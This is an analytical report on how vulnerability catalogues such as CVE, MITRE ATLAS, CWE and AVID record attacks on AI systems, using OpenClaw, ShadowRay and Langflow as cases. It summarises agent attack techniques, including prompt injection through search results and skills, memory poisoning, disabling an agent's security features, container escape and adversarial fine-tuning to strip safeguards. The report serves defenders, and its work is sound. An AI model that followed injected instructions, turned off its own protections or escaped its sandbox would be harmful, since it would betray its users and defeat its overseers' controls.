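MITRE reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but didn't identify them. It also wrote that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere, so by "unique" it probably meant new to ATLAS. For example, the investigation's table includes changing an agent's configuration, which researchers had already done to the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot in 2025.

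The table covers nine tactics, from Initial Access to Impact. For each technique MITRE describes the fault in OpenClaw that makes it possible and recommends mitigations. Six of the techniques show the range:

| Technique | Tactic | Fault in OpenClaw | Mitigation in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection | Execution | The agent follows instructions found in search results, messages and skills | Filter what the model reads and writes; restrict the use of tools on untrusted data |
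| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Persistence | The agent stores web text, user commands and skill output together, with no trust levels or expiry dates | Protect the memory, keep logs and separate the agent's components |
| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Credential Access | One agent can reach files, credentials and the network without approval | Reduce the agent's permissions |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Impact | The agent can delete data without approval | Require a human to approve such actions |
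| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Defense Evasion | Hostile input can turn off the agent's security features | Still under investigation |
| Escape to Host | Privilege Escalation | Commands can run outside the container | Still under investigation |

MITRE calls these faults vulnerabilities, but in CVE's terms most are design weaknesses. To remove the fault in the agent's memory, for example, OpenClaw would have to record where each memory came from and treat text from a stranger's website differently from a user's command. A developer can't do that by correcting a line of code.

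Sundar (2026) writes in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that MITRE's team also identified the "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". Blocking a technique that many attacks depend on stops all of them. MITRE found that the most common techniques were prompt injection, getting the agent to use one of its tools, and changing the agent's configuration.

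No technique on that list appears in all four case studies. Prompt injection and tool misuse each appear in three, and a configuration change appears in two. A company that had blocked every prompt injection would still have been vulnerable to DepthFirst's link. The four case studies are also weak evidence of what adversaries rely on, because they are demonstrations by researchers, and criminals may prefer easier methods.

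#### The AVID import

AVID's records for this case came from CVE. Its report on the sandbox flaw, AVID-2026-R0214, repeats GitHub's description and links to the NVD entry (AVID, 2026). Majumdar credits the OpenClawCVEs project for the imported records, so CVE-2026-25253 probably has an AVID report as well.

The CVE, NVD and AVID entries on the sandbox flaw all go back to GitHub's record, so they don't confirm one another. AVID's import is still useful for someone who wants to see an agent's software flaws beside the results of jailbreak tests. AVID's software can also import ATLAS case studies, but Majumdar doesn't list any among the sources of the new reports, so AVID may have nothing on the poisoned skill or the web page that hijacks the agent.

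#### What one catalogue would have missed

A company that followed only CVE would have installed version 2026.1.29 and fixed both recorded flaws, but three of the four demonstrations could still have worked. The update wouldn't correct a badly configured proxy or replace keys that an intruder had already copied. HiddenLayer's instructions are in a file in the user's workspace, which an update probably wouldn't change, so someone would have to open the file and delete them.

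Other steps don't depend on a mistake that a patch could correct. A poisoned skill works because the agent reads its instructions and acts on them, which is also what makes ordinary skills useful. In O'Reilly's test, the agent asked for permission before contacting his server, but the server's address resembled the registry's and users could easily approve it. MITRE recommends human approval among its mitigations, and this test shows how it can fail.

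If the company had used only ATLAS, it would have known about all four demonstrations but not about the sandbox flaw, which none of the case studies covers. The case study on DepthFirst's attack cites CVE-2026-25253 but doesn't give the fixed version. MITRE also had no mitigation yet for three of that attack's steps: the malicious link, the configuration change and the container escape. The CVE record offered a simple remedy, which was to update the control page so that it no longer leaked the token.

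With only AVID, the company could have learned which version fixed the sandbox flaw, but it would have had little reason to check its proxy or its skills.

Criminals soon used some of the same methods. Conscia, a security company, reports that a scan of the skill registry found 341 malicious skills, 12% of the total, and that later scans found more than 800. Most of the 341 installed software that steals passwords and other data from Macs. Trellix describes attackers who trick users into pasting a harmful command or installing a fake companion tool, and others who hide prompt injections in emails and documents. MITRE still classifies O'Reilly's skill as an exercise, so that label doesn't show how dangerous an attack method is.

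The OpenClaw community works with both kinds of catalogue. It publishes advisories for individual flaws, and its draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* uses the matrix to set out threats to the agent, the gateway and the skill registry.

### ShadowRay

Ray is an open-source framework, maintained by the company Anyscale, that splits the work of training or running AI models across a group of computers, called a *cluster*. Other programs submit code through an interface called the Jobs API, and Ray runs whatever it receives. The Jobs API did not check who was sending the code, so anyone who could reach it over a network could run programs on the cluster and read the data there.

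Researchers reported five flaws in Ray, and Anyscale quickly fixed four. It refused to treat the fifth, a lack of authentication, as a vulnerability. According to The Record, Anyscale called this a deliberate design decision, and Ray's documentation already told users to run it only inside a strictly controlled network.

Anyscale had a reasonable case, because Ray is designed to run other people's code and can do so safely on a cluster behind a firewall. Under the CVE rules for functions that have a secure use, whoever put the cluster on the internet would be at fault. But Ray's dashboard, which provides the Jobs API, accepted connections on every network interface by default, so a user who had missed the warning in the documentation could expose a cluster without changing any settings.

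#### A disputed record

MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) appeared on 28 November 2023. By then, according to the start date in ATLAS, attackers had been breaking into Ray clusters for 12 weeks, although this was not yet publicly known. The CVE record is tagged "disputed" and includes Anyscale's view that the report is "irrelevant". NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) also shows "disputed" beneath the identifier.

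The security company Oligo publicly disclosed the attacks on 26 March 2024, according to R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. By then, attackers had broken into thousands of exposed servers. In *ShadowRay*, Oligo called the flaw a "shadow vulnerability" because many development teams did not know about it and most static scanning tools, which check software without running it, did not detect it.

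The disputed flaw stayed in CVE and the NVD, but it was missing from the results of the tools that companies use to read those databases. A scanner that reports every disputed flaw will produce many false alarms, so its maker has a reason to leave them out. The company that runs the scanner then sees a clean result for Ray and may never learn that a record exists. Oligo sells a product that monitors software while it runs, so it has an interest in pointing out the limits of static scanners. The ATLAS case study repeats Oligo's claim and is not independent support for it.

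Other fields could have hidden the flaw even from a scanner that included disputed records:

- MITRE put "n/a" for the vendor, the product and the version. CISA later added Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the two versions in the description. A scanner that looked for exact matches would pass over any other version, although the missing check was not limited to those two.
- MITRE gave no weakness type. CISA chose CWE-918, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf. CWE has a separate type for missing authentication, which fits the description better.
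- CISA set the exploitation field to "poc", meaning that a working demonstration exists, on 29 March 2024. Oligo had announced real attacks three days earlier. The field still had that value when MITRE last updated the record in December 2025.

CISA gave CVE-2026-25253 the same "poc" value, based on DepthFirst's demonstration. A program that reads only this field can't tell a flaw that researchers have demonstrated from one that criminals have used for months. The severity score was a better warning. CISA rated the Ray flaw 9.8, a point above the OpenClaw flaws, because an attacker can exploit it without an account or a click from a user.

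#### The same attacks in ATLAS and ATT&CK

ATLAS has no field for a vendor's objection. MITRE classifies ShadowRay as an incident, the kind of evidence that earns a technique the rating Realized, and mentions the dispute only in the summary. The case study has seven steps:

1. The attackers scanned the internet for Ray dashboards.
2. They submitted their own code through the Jobs API.
3. They could collect models and data from the cluster.
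4. They could collect stored keys for services such as OpenAI, Hugging Face and Stripe.
5. They could send what they had found to their own computers.
6. With a Hugging Face key, they could replace the victim's models with malicious ones.
7. They used the costly processors to mine cryptocurrency and could spend the victim's money with the stolen keys.

Oligo found cryptocurrency miners and signs of remote control on the clusters. The model replacement in step 6 is only a possibility, even though MITRE labels the case an incident, so a team that wants to know what attackers have done has to read each step.

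MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), the ATT&CK record of the attack, lists ten techniques. It includes details that ATLAS leaves out, such as the theft of password hashes and the disguised Python code. These details help a team search its computers for signs of a break-in. ATLAS has more on models and AI service keys. Both record that the attackers exploited a flaw in a system open to the internet.

Neither matrix would have helped during the first wave of attacks, because MITRE created the ATT&CK record in December 2024 and dated the ATLAS case study March 2025, almost a year after Oligo's disclosure. The CVE record was much earlier. The matrices became useful in preparing for later attacks, because either one gave a team reason to check whether outsiders could reach its Ray clusters. The team could check this for any version of Ray without deciding whether Anyscale was right.

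#### ShadowRay 2.0

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new group that was using the same flaw in November 2025 and may have started in September 2024. The group used each captured cluster to search for more victims, so the attack spread by itself. It tried to limit its mining to about 60% of a cluster's processing power to avoid notice, and it shut down rival miners. One captured server gave access to 240 gigabytes of a company's source code, models and datasets.

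Lumelsky and Elbaz, who work at Oligo, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. Some were decoys to attract attackers, and the researchers had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. GitLab removed the group's account on 5 November, and by 10 November the group was distributing its software through GitHub. When GitHub blocked it a week later, the group opened a new account within two hours.

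There was no fixed version, so even up-to-date clusters were open to attack. Users had to put the dashboard behind a firewall or a login. Both matrices are out of date on this campaign. ATT&CK lists the attacks as last seen in March 2024, and the ATLAS case study covers only the first wave, although MITRE revised the study in July 2026.

#### A second record, rejected

Anyscale eventually let Ray users require a token, starting in version 2.52.0, but the setting is off by default. The security company VulnCheck issued CVE-2025-34351 for that default.

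The CVE Program rejected CVE-2025-34351 through its dispute process. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), MITRE requested the rejection because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and because the new record conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. These reasons are hard to reconcile, because if Anyscale's security model settles the matter, it should also count against the older record, which remains published.

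GitHub's advisory on the same default remained in place after the CVE Program decided that the setting was not a vulnerability. OSV's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025) still rated it critical, at 9.3, after an update in February 2026. A company that checked OSV could therefore get an urgent warning, which was more useful than the CVE rejection to anyone with a Ray cluster on the internet.

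### The records side by side

| Record | OpenClaw | ShadowRay |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | Two flaws in versions before 2026.1.29, mapped to CWE-669 and CWE-78 and both scored 8.8 | One disputed flaw in Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, which CISA mapped to CWE-918 and scored 9.8; a second record rejected |
| CISA's exploitation field | "poc" for CVE-2026-25253 and "none" for CVE-2026-24763 | "poc", despite months of attacks |
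| NVD | The same short description of CVE-2026-25253 as in CVE | The CVE description, marked "Disputed" |
| ATLAS | Four exercises with 49 steps, one of them linked to a CVE | One incident with seven steps, linked to the disputed CVE |
| ATT&CK | Not used in MITRE's investigation | One campaign with ten techniques, last seen in March 2024 |
| AVID | A copy of CVE-2026-24763 and probably one of CVE-2026-25253 | Not mentioned in Majumdar's account of the 2026 rebuild |
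| Remedy | Update for the two CVEs; for the rest, check the proxy, skills, stored instructions and permissions | Keep the dashboard off the internet and turn on token authentication where available |

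## How far do the catalogues overlap?

OpenClaw and Ray each have records in several catalogues, but the number of records is a poor guide to how much the catalogues overlap. Two catalogues can record the same event, or they can describe the same idea differently, one as a mistake and the other as a method of attack. One catalogue can also copy its entries from another, and the copies add no new evidence.

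### The same event and the same idea

Few events appear in both CVE and ATLAS. The one-click attack on OpenClaw does, but the poisoned skill is only in ATLAS. The attack in AML.CS0028, a case study that the security company Trend Micro submitted to ATLAS, is most likely only there too. The case study covers data poisoning against an AI model running in a cloud container. Trend Micro found more than 8,000 container registries exposed to the internet, 70% of which let outsiders write to them. A registry is usually exposed because the people who set it up made a mistake, so a CNA would have no faulty product to name.

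ATLAS also contains far fewer events than the AI Incident Database, and matching the two collections takes a lot of reading. The AI Incident Database has optional fields for details such as the attacker's intent, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that these are empty in most entries.

Ideas overlap more than events do. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, matched eleven types of attack to entries in ATLAS and in the taxonomy that NIST published as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Adding CWE and AVID gives up to four names for one idea:

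| Idea | AI-specific weakness in CWE | Technique in ATLAS | Attack in NIST's taxonomy | Category in AVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | CWE-1427 | AML.T0051 | NISTAML.015 and NISTAML.018, among others | None of its own |
| Adversarial example | CWE-1039 | AML.T0015 and AML.T0043 | NISTAML.022 and NISTAML.025 | Adversarial example |
| Model extraction | None | AML.T0024.002 | NISTAML.031 | Model theft |
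| Poisoned training data | None | AML.T0020, among others | NISTAML.013, among others | Data poisoning |

Entries in the same row are related but not interchangeable. A developer can use CWE-1427 to find where a product mixes instructions with untrusted text. A tester can use AML.T0051 to plan an attack on a finished product, whether or not its developer made that mistake.

### How many CVE records concern AI?

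Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, measured how much of the CVE List concerns AI. The study used a group of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. One agent proposed a category for each record and another criticised the choice. The shares convert to these approximate counts:

| Category | Share of CVEs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,344 |
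| Adversarial AI (attacks on the AI itself) | 0.52% | 666 |
| All AI-related | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Two-thirds of the AI-related CVE records describe familiar kinds of software flaw in AI products. CVE and the AI-specific part of ATLAS overlap mainly in the other third, about one in every 190 CVE records. Maugeri found that disclosures of this kind had increased since 2024.

AI-related records are so rare that the totals are very sensitive to classifier mistakes. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of ordinary records as AI-related, about 1,270 of the 2,010 records would be false alarms. At an error rate of 0.1%, there would be about 126. To trust the total, a reader needs to know the error rate on ordinary records, which a general accuracy figure could hide.

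The classifier can also miss records. The CVE description of OpenClaw's token flaw mentions a gateway address and a token but not AI, so a language model with no prior information about OpenClaw could misclassify it as an ordinary web flaw. Maugeri recommends giving future classifiers more text, including the full advisory and the related CWE entries.

The study also sorted the adversarial records into NIST's categories and found some categories under-represented. That result depends partly on how NIST divides the categories. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that NIST has separate entries for indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs", although both describe the same attacks with different aims. NIST also gives model poisoning three identifiers. A category can therefore look empty because the classifier put similar records in a closely related one.

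#### Rival counts

*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a Trend Micro report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counts 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025, identified with a keyword filter and then a language model check. Its yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to 5,513 out of 167,160 CVEs, or 3.3%, about twice Maugeri's share.

Part of the difference may come from the dates each dataset covers. Girnus and colleagues count 118,996 CVEs of all kinds up to the end of 2024, so Maugeri's 128,000 records may stop early in 2025, before the busiest months. But leaving out 2025 only lowers the Trend Micro share to 2.8%.

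The definition of "AI-related" probably matters more. Just over half of the 6,086 records concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, including NVIDIA's drivers. A flaw in a graphics driver can affect a gaming computer as well as one that trains models. Without the hardware records, 2,959 remain, or 1.3% of all CVEs from 2018 to 2025. That share is close to Maugeri's, although the years differ.

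Two studies may use the same label but count different things. Maugeri's "AI supply chain" category has about 1,344 records and includes ordinary flaws across AI software. The Trend Micro report's category of the same name has 114, because it covers only things like package managers and model registries. The report puts flaws in frameworks like PyTorch in a separate category.

The number of AI-related CVEs depends on how the term is defined, and other security companies have defined it differently. Expel included the products of 50 AI vendors and tracked more than 1,250 CVEs. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) left out secondary tools and found four AI-related CVEs in 2024, all prompt injections. Girnus and colleagues counted 1,583 for the same year, about 400 times as many.

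A rising count doesn't always mean that AI products are becoming less safe. The Trend Micro total rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mainly because Google audited its own framework, TensorFlow, and published what it found.

### Attacks missing from ATLAS

Two groups of researchers have looked for attacks that ATLAS lacks. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, compared 26 ATLAS case studies with 12 cases from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They also had AI agents extract attack methods from 300 papers, drawn at random from 4,820 search results. They report several threats beyond ATLAS's coverage, including these:

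- stealing a commercial language model by querying it
- extracting data that a model has memorised
- *preference-guided optimisation*, in which the attacker asks a model to compare candidate inputs and uses its answers to improve the attack

ATLAS already had techniques for the first two. Kiribuchi and colleagues match model extraction to AML.T0024.002 and data extraction to AML.T0057. Foundjem and colleagues may have meant that ATLAS had no case study of these particular attacks, which would be a much smaller gap. Their table also gives EXF-T1041 as the ATLAS identifier for model extraction, but ATLAS doesn't use identifiers of that form, and in ATT&CK T1041 is a technique for sending stolen data through the attacker's control channel.

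Preference-guided optimisation is a better candidate for a gap in ATLAS, but whether it counts as one depends on how finely ATLAS should divide its techniques. MITRE could give it a separate entry or treat it as another way to produce a jailbreak.

The choice of incidents is also questionable. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database for words such as "attack" and checked the descriptions, but their 12 cases include the theft of $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund run by code on a blockchain. The thieves exploited a mistake in that code, and no AI model was involved. In another case, poachers got past a wildlife park's security system and killed four rhinos. Two security professionals checked the study's vulnerability tags and agreed closely (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), but those tags record where a flaw occurs, not whether ATLAS covers it.

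The comparison by Kiribuchi and colleagues is easier to check because it goes through ATLAS entry by entry. They found five attacks that ATLAS didn't show:

- *Attribute inference*: the attacker works out a private fact about someone in the training data.
- *Property inference*: the attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of patients with a disease.
- *Prompt stealing*: the attacker reconstructs someone's prompt from what the model produced.
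- *Adversarial fine-tuning*: the attacker trains a model further to remove its safeguards.
- *Rowhammer*: the attacker accesses parts of a computer's memory so often that neighbouring parts change, which can alter or reveal a model's weights.

NIST's taxonomy covers four of these and lacks only adversarial fine-tuning. ATLAS accepts techniques that researchers have shown only in a laboratory, so its rules don't explain why the five were missing. Some of them could fit into existing entries if those were read broadly. Adversarial fine-tuning, for example, is close to poisoning a model.

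#### Whether later releases filled the gaps

ATLAS has almost doubled in size since these comparisons. Foundjem and colleagues worked with 52 techniques and 39 sub-techniques, and release 2026.07 has 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. The May release (MITRE ATLAS, 2026) already had 101 techniques, so most of the increase came before the summer.

The growth has mostly been in other areas. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the Secure AI project with helping to develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and identify agents and language models as the areas of expansion. Its members include banks, a hospital company and security vendors. Organisations like these have good reason to worry about their chatbots and agents, but less reason to submit a memory attack they have seen only in research papers.

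ATLAS may therefore still lack separate techniques for the five gaps. MITRE now publishes a release every month and has made it easier for outsiders to propose entries, so filling the gaps depends mainly on someone arguing for new entries. Until then, a team whose model was trained on medical records should check both ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy for inference attacks.

### CWE's list of AI weaknesses

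CWE version 4.20, released on 30 April 2026, introduced a *view* called *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (CWE-1448). A view is a selection of existing entries for a particular audience, and this one contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then on the list. CNAs must not map a CVE record to the view itself, because it isn't a weakness.

Only four of the 17 are specific to AI:

| Weakness | The mistake |
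|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A recognition system doesn't properly detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to fool it |
| CWE-1426 | A product doesn't properly check what a generative model produces |
| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts in a way that lets outside text pass for the developer's instructions |
| CWE-1434 | A developer chooses model settings that cause too many wrong or unexpected outputs |

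The other 13 are general mistakes that often occur in AI products, such as command injection, missing authorisation and unsafe deserialization. Data from Girnus and colleagues support this selection, as eight of the ten most common weakness types in their AI-related CVEs are among the 13, and none of the ten is specific to AI. But only 664 of their 6,086 records had a CWE type, so the ranking could change if CNAs filled in the field more often.

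The four AI weaknesses don't match ATLAS techniques one to one. A developer can make the mistake described in CWE-1434 and get bad outputs without any attacker, so there is no technique for ATLAS to record. ATLAS also has techniques for stealing models and poisoning data, but none of the four weaknesses is specific to either attack.

According to a note in the view, progress is slow because most recent research concentrates on attacks, so it is "still difficult to distinguish common AI/ML related attacks from the underlying ...". CWE-1427, for example, lists "prompt injection", the name of the attack, as another term for the weakness.

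The note also says that a model's learned behaviour can be a weakness, because CWE defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data. NVIDIA argues that a model under attack is working as designed. That would not exclude the model's behaviour from CWE, though it could still be a reason not to assign it a CVE record.

#### What CWE 5.0 changed

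CWE released version 5.0 on 28 October 2026. According to CWE's *News & Events* (2026), it added 16 weaknesses, removed three from use and made major changes to 1,179 entries, about four in five. It also introduced a relation called "Overlaps" for the uncommon cases where two weaknesses partly coincide. The relation works in both directions, and an editor can add a note explaining it or record how the two weaknesses differ.

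This could help with flaws like the one in the imaginary mail assistant. The assistant treated a stranger's email as instructions, which fits CWE-1427, and put the stranger's image URL into a summary without checking it, which fits CWE-1426. If CWE linked the two entries, a CNA that found one would see the other. But the relation only connects weaknesses to each other, so it can't show that CWE-1427 and AML.T0051 cover the same idea.

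Version 5.0 of CWE also lets entries name stages of AI development when they explain how a mistake arises or how to detect or prevent it. Editors previously had to fit this information into the stages of ordinary software development. It is less clear whether any of the 16 new weaknesses is specific to AI. CWE-1461, the one CWE presents in most detail, concerns hardware designs that behave differently in simulation and in the finished circuit.

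Many tools won't reflect these changes for a while. CWE published version 4.21 on the same day for software that can't read the new format. In that version, some of the new information appears only as human-readable notes that programs can't easily process.

### From a CVE to a weakness and a technique

The PyTorch flaw CVE-2025-32434 shows how an analyst can connect the catalogues. Its record gives the weakness as CWE-502, unsafe deserialization, which is one of the 13 general weaknesses in CWE's AI view. There the ready-made links run out, and the analyst has to think through how someone would use the flaw:

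1. The attacker hides commands in a model file. Kiribuchi and colleagues match this kind of attack to a technique that ATLAS then called Inject Payload (AML.T0018.001).
2. The attacker publishes the file for others to download (Publish Poisoned Models, AML.T0058).
3. The victim's company takes the model as a component of its own system (AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model, AML.T0010.003).
4. Someone at the company loads the file and the commands run (Unsafe AI Artifacts, AML.T0011.000).

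In this example, one CVE maps to one weakness and four techniques. PyTorch's update affects only the last step, because it stops the commands from running when the file is loaded in the safer mode. Another attacker might skip the second step and send the file directly to an employee, so this mapping holds for only one version of the attack.

In the reverse direction, a single technique or weakness maps to many cases. AML.T0011.000 also applies to the later flaw in PyTorch's safer mode and to the one in PyTorch Lightning, each with its own CVE. It also applies to the altered chat template, which exploits no software flaw and may have no CVE. CWE-502 leads to still more records, many of them for products that are unrelated to AI and fall outside ATLAS.

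In *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, Pispa and Halunen argue for this reason that ATLAS can't serve as a classification of vulnerabilities. If one vulnerability makes several attacks possible, an editor must file it under one attack or enter it several times. They also object that some ATLAS techniques involve using a product as its maker intended, so there is no vulnerability to classify. Both points are fair, but MITRE designed ATLAS to describe attacks, and a many-to-many mapping is a problem only for someone who wants to list each flaw in a single place.

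Researchers can also map the same flaw differently. Foundjem and colleagues put CVE-2025-32434 in the pre-training stage because their method assigns each flaw to the earliest stage at which someone could trigger it. A company that loads a downloaded model but never trains one is just as exposed, and could miss the flaw if it searched only under deployment.

Software can suggest mappings between catalogues. Foundjem and colleagues describe two earlier projects that did this for ATT&CK. One used features of a vulnerability, such as its severity score, to predict an attacker's tactics. The other used a neural network trained on threat reports to link CVEs to techniques. Both relied on ATT&CK alone, so they could only suggest methods already in that matrix.

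#### Why the counts can't be added

Adding the numbers of CVEs, ATLAS techniques and AVID reports would not give a meaningful total of threats to AI, because they count different things. OpenClaw's sandbox flaw alone would count three times, once each for CVE, the NVD and AVID, and many of the steps in MITRE's OpenClaw case studies repeat the same techniques.

The same problem arises within a single catalogue. Girnus and colleagues sort 6,086 records into eight categories, but the category counts add up to 8,204 because a record can belong to several categories. In CWE's AI view, the group of AI-specific weaknesses has four entries and the group of general ones has 16, but the total is 17 because three of the AI-specific weaknesses are in both groups.

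The combined total for two catalogues would be the sum of their entries minus the number they share. Counting shared entries would require deciding when two entries are the same, and CVE and ATLAS have no common unit for that comparison. The share of ATLAS case studies that cite a CVE would be a more useful figure, because its numerator and denominator both count case studies.

### AVID's Taxonomy Library and imported entries

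AVID tries to bring several schemes together in its Taxonomy Library, which contains its own taxonomy and can also hold others. AVID's taxonomy classifies failures by type of harm and stage of development. The library stores every taxonomy in the format of MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information, so a program can read them all in the same way.

A shared format doesn't settle which categories to use. Pispa and Halunen find some of AVID's categories too broad, such as environmental safety, and others too narrow, such as excessive queries. They also ask what the vulnerability is when a model merely can't explain its decisions. Their main complaint, that AVID leaves out everything after development, is harder to accept because AVID's last stage is deployment, and Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce a 2025 report on a biased language model that AVID filed under that stage.

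AVID's software has connectors that import NVD entries and ATLAS case studies as AVID records. An NVD entry fits well because it describes one flaw and can become one report. A case study fits less well because it describes a sequence of steps. The ShadowRay attack, for example, began with a missing login check, continued with the theft of keys and could have ended with malicious models. In AVID's taxonomy it could count as a software vulnerability, an information leak or a compromised model. A report can carry several of these labels, but labels alone don't preserve the order of the steps, which defenders need to know to see where to interrupt the attack.

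MITRE ATLAS's *October 2021* (2021) records that 14 of ATLAS's 16 tactics at the time came from ATT&CK, along with several techniques. ATT&CK has since begun to cover AI too. Its October 2026 release, as described by MITRE, includes techniques that use AI, techniques that focus on it, and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government systems. That campaign overlaps little with ATLAS, which mainly covers attacks on AI systems.

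Copies also go out of date. A MISP version of MITRE ATLAS still lists "Create Proxy ML Model", a technique ATLAS now calls "Create Proxy AI Model". A search by name could miss one of the two, although a search by identifier would match both.

An imported entry may also lack the links that would make it useful. MITRE D3FEND, a catalogue of defences, includes a copy of AML.T0010 under the name *AI Supply Chain Compromise*. D3FEND normally links an attack to the files, accounts or other parts of a system that it touches, but this entry has no such links yet, and D3FEND invites readers to contribute them.

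## Why do security teams consult more than one catalogue?

Security teams consult several catalogues because different tasks need different information, and because every catalogue has gaps and delays that another can partly make up for.

### Matching catalogues to tasks

| Task | What the team needs to know | Where to look first | What is missing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Whether an installed version has a known flaw, and which version fixes it | CVE, the NVD and OSV | Mistakes in the company's own set-up |
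| Threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system) | Which attacks apply to this kind of system | ATLAS | Product versions and fixes |
| Red teaming | Methods to try, with examples | ATLAS techniques and case studies | How often a method works on this particular model |
| Detection | What an attack looks like in a computer's logs | ATT&CK, then ATLAS | Whether the company's logs hold the necessary data |
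| Code review | Which mistakes to look for | CWE | Whether attackers are using them |
| Choosing a model | How a model has failed in earlier tests | AVID | Most models and versions |

ATT&CK comes first for detection because many attacks on AI systems end in ordinary steps, such as reading a password file or sending data to an unfamiliar server. It also offers more to a team that watches logs. MITRE's April 2026 release contains 697 detection strategies for company networks and 1,758 analytics, which describe the events to look for.

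### Deciding which flaw to fix first

A patching team can't study every new CVE. A CVE record establishes that a flaw exists. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out at a CVE Program forum in July that it doesn't show whether a company should fix that flaw first. Teams use four main aids to decide which flaws to prioritize.

CVSS base severity scores reflect how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much harm an attack could do, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

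Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the single number with a few questions, whose answers are used to decide how soon to act. CISA uses this method for the short assessments it adds to CVE records.

The fourth aid is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear action for users to take. An attack on a decoy computer counts as evidence, but a scan for vulnerable machines or a researcher's demonstration does not. CISA could not list the malicious postmark-mcp package or a typical jailbreak, however often attackers used them, because neither has a CVE identifier.

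In June 2026, CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to combine this information when they schedule updates. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), an agency has to answer four questions about each flaw:

- Is the affected system open to the public?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE. Only the agency using the system can answer the first, because the answer depends on where the agency has put the system.

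If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must fix it within three days and also check for a break-in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. At one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be more common than that and doubts that over a hundred agencies can meet them. Verizon's figures support his doubt. Organisations in general fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days.

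### Langflow: exploited within a day

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. A user can make the result, called a *flow*, public so that visitors can run it without logging in. The flaw CVE-2026-33017 let a visitor replace the stored flow with their own. If the new flow contained Python code, Langflow ran it on the server. An attacker could do this with one web request and no account.

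The security company Sysdig, which reported the first attacks, set up decoy Langflow servers within hours of the public advisory. Its *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) gives the times of the advisory and the first attack. The other dates in this table come from the CVE record and from tests by two researchers.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March 2026, 20:05 | Langflow's advisory appears on GitHub |
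| 18 March, 16:04 | The first attack reaches a decoy |
| 20 March, 04:52 | GitHub publishes the CVE record |
| 25 March | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue |
| 26 March | Researchers show that the supposedly fixed version is still vulnerable |

The first attackers only ran a harmless command to confirm that the flaw worked. Within about 25 hours of the advisory, another was copying the server's environment variables, where Langflow users often keep passwords and keys for AI services. Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses in 48 hours, but four of them probably belonged to one operator. These attacks were all on decoys, so they show how fast attackers moved but not how many companies they broke into.

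CISA's listing supports the main finding. In the CVE Program's record, *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026), CISA lists exploitation as "active", automation as "yes" and technical impact as "total". A federal agency with a public Langflow server would now have three days to act, whereas in March, under the older directive, CISA gave agencies until 8 April.

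A team that waited for the CVE record would have acted almost 37 hours after the first attacker, and one that waited for the KEV listing would have acted a week later. Only teams that followed Langflow's advisories on GitHub could have acted in time.

The scores also show why a team needs more than one measure. NIST gave Langflow's flaw 9.8 under CVSS 3.1, one point more than Amazon gave the flaw in Kiro Web. The difference comes entirely from the judgement that an attack on Langflow needs no action by a victim. EPSS separates serious flaws more sharply. By 11 November, according to GCVE (2026), it put the chance of further exploitation of the Langflow flaw at 96%, higher than for 99.8% of scored flaws. However, a high EPSS score is less impressive eight months after the attacks began than it would have been on the first day.

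#### A fix that did not work

The catalogues also differed on which version fixed the vulnerability. The CVE record listed every version before 1.9.0 as affected, while the NVD, GitHub's advisory database and Langflow's own release notes indicated that 1.8.2 contained the fix. Users asked for a ready-made container of 1.8.2 so they could update.

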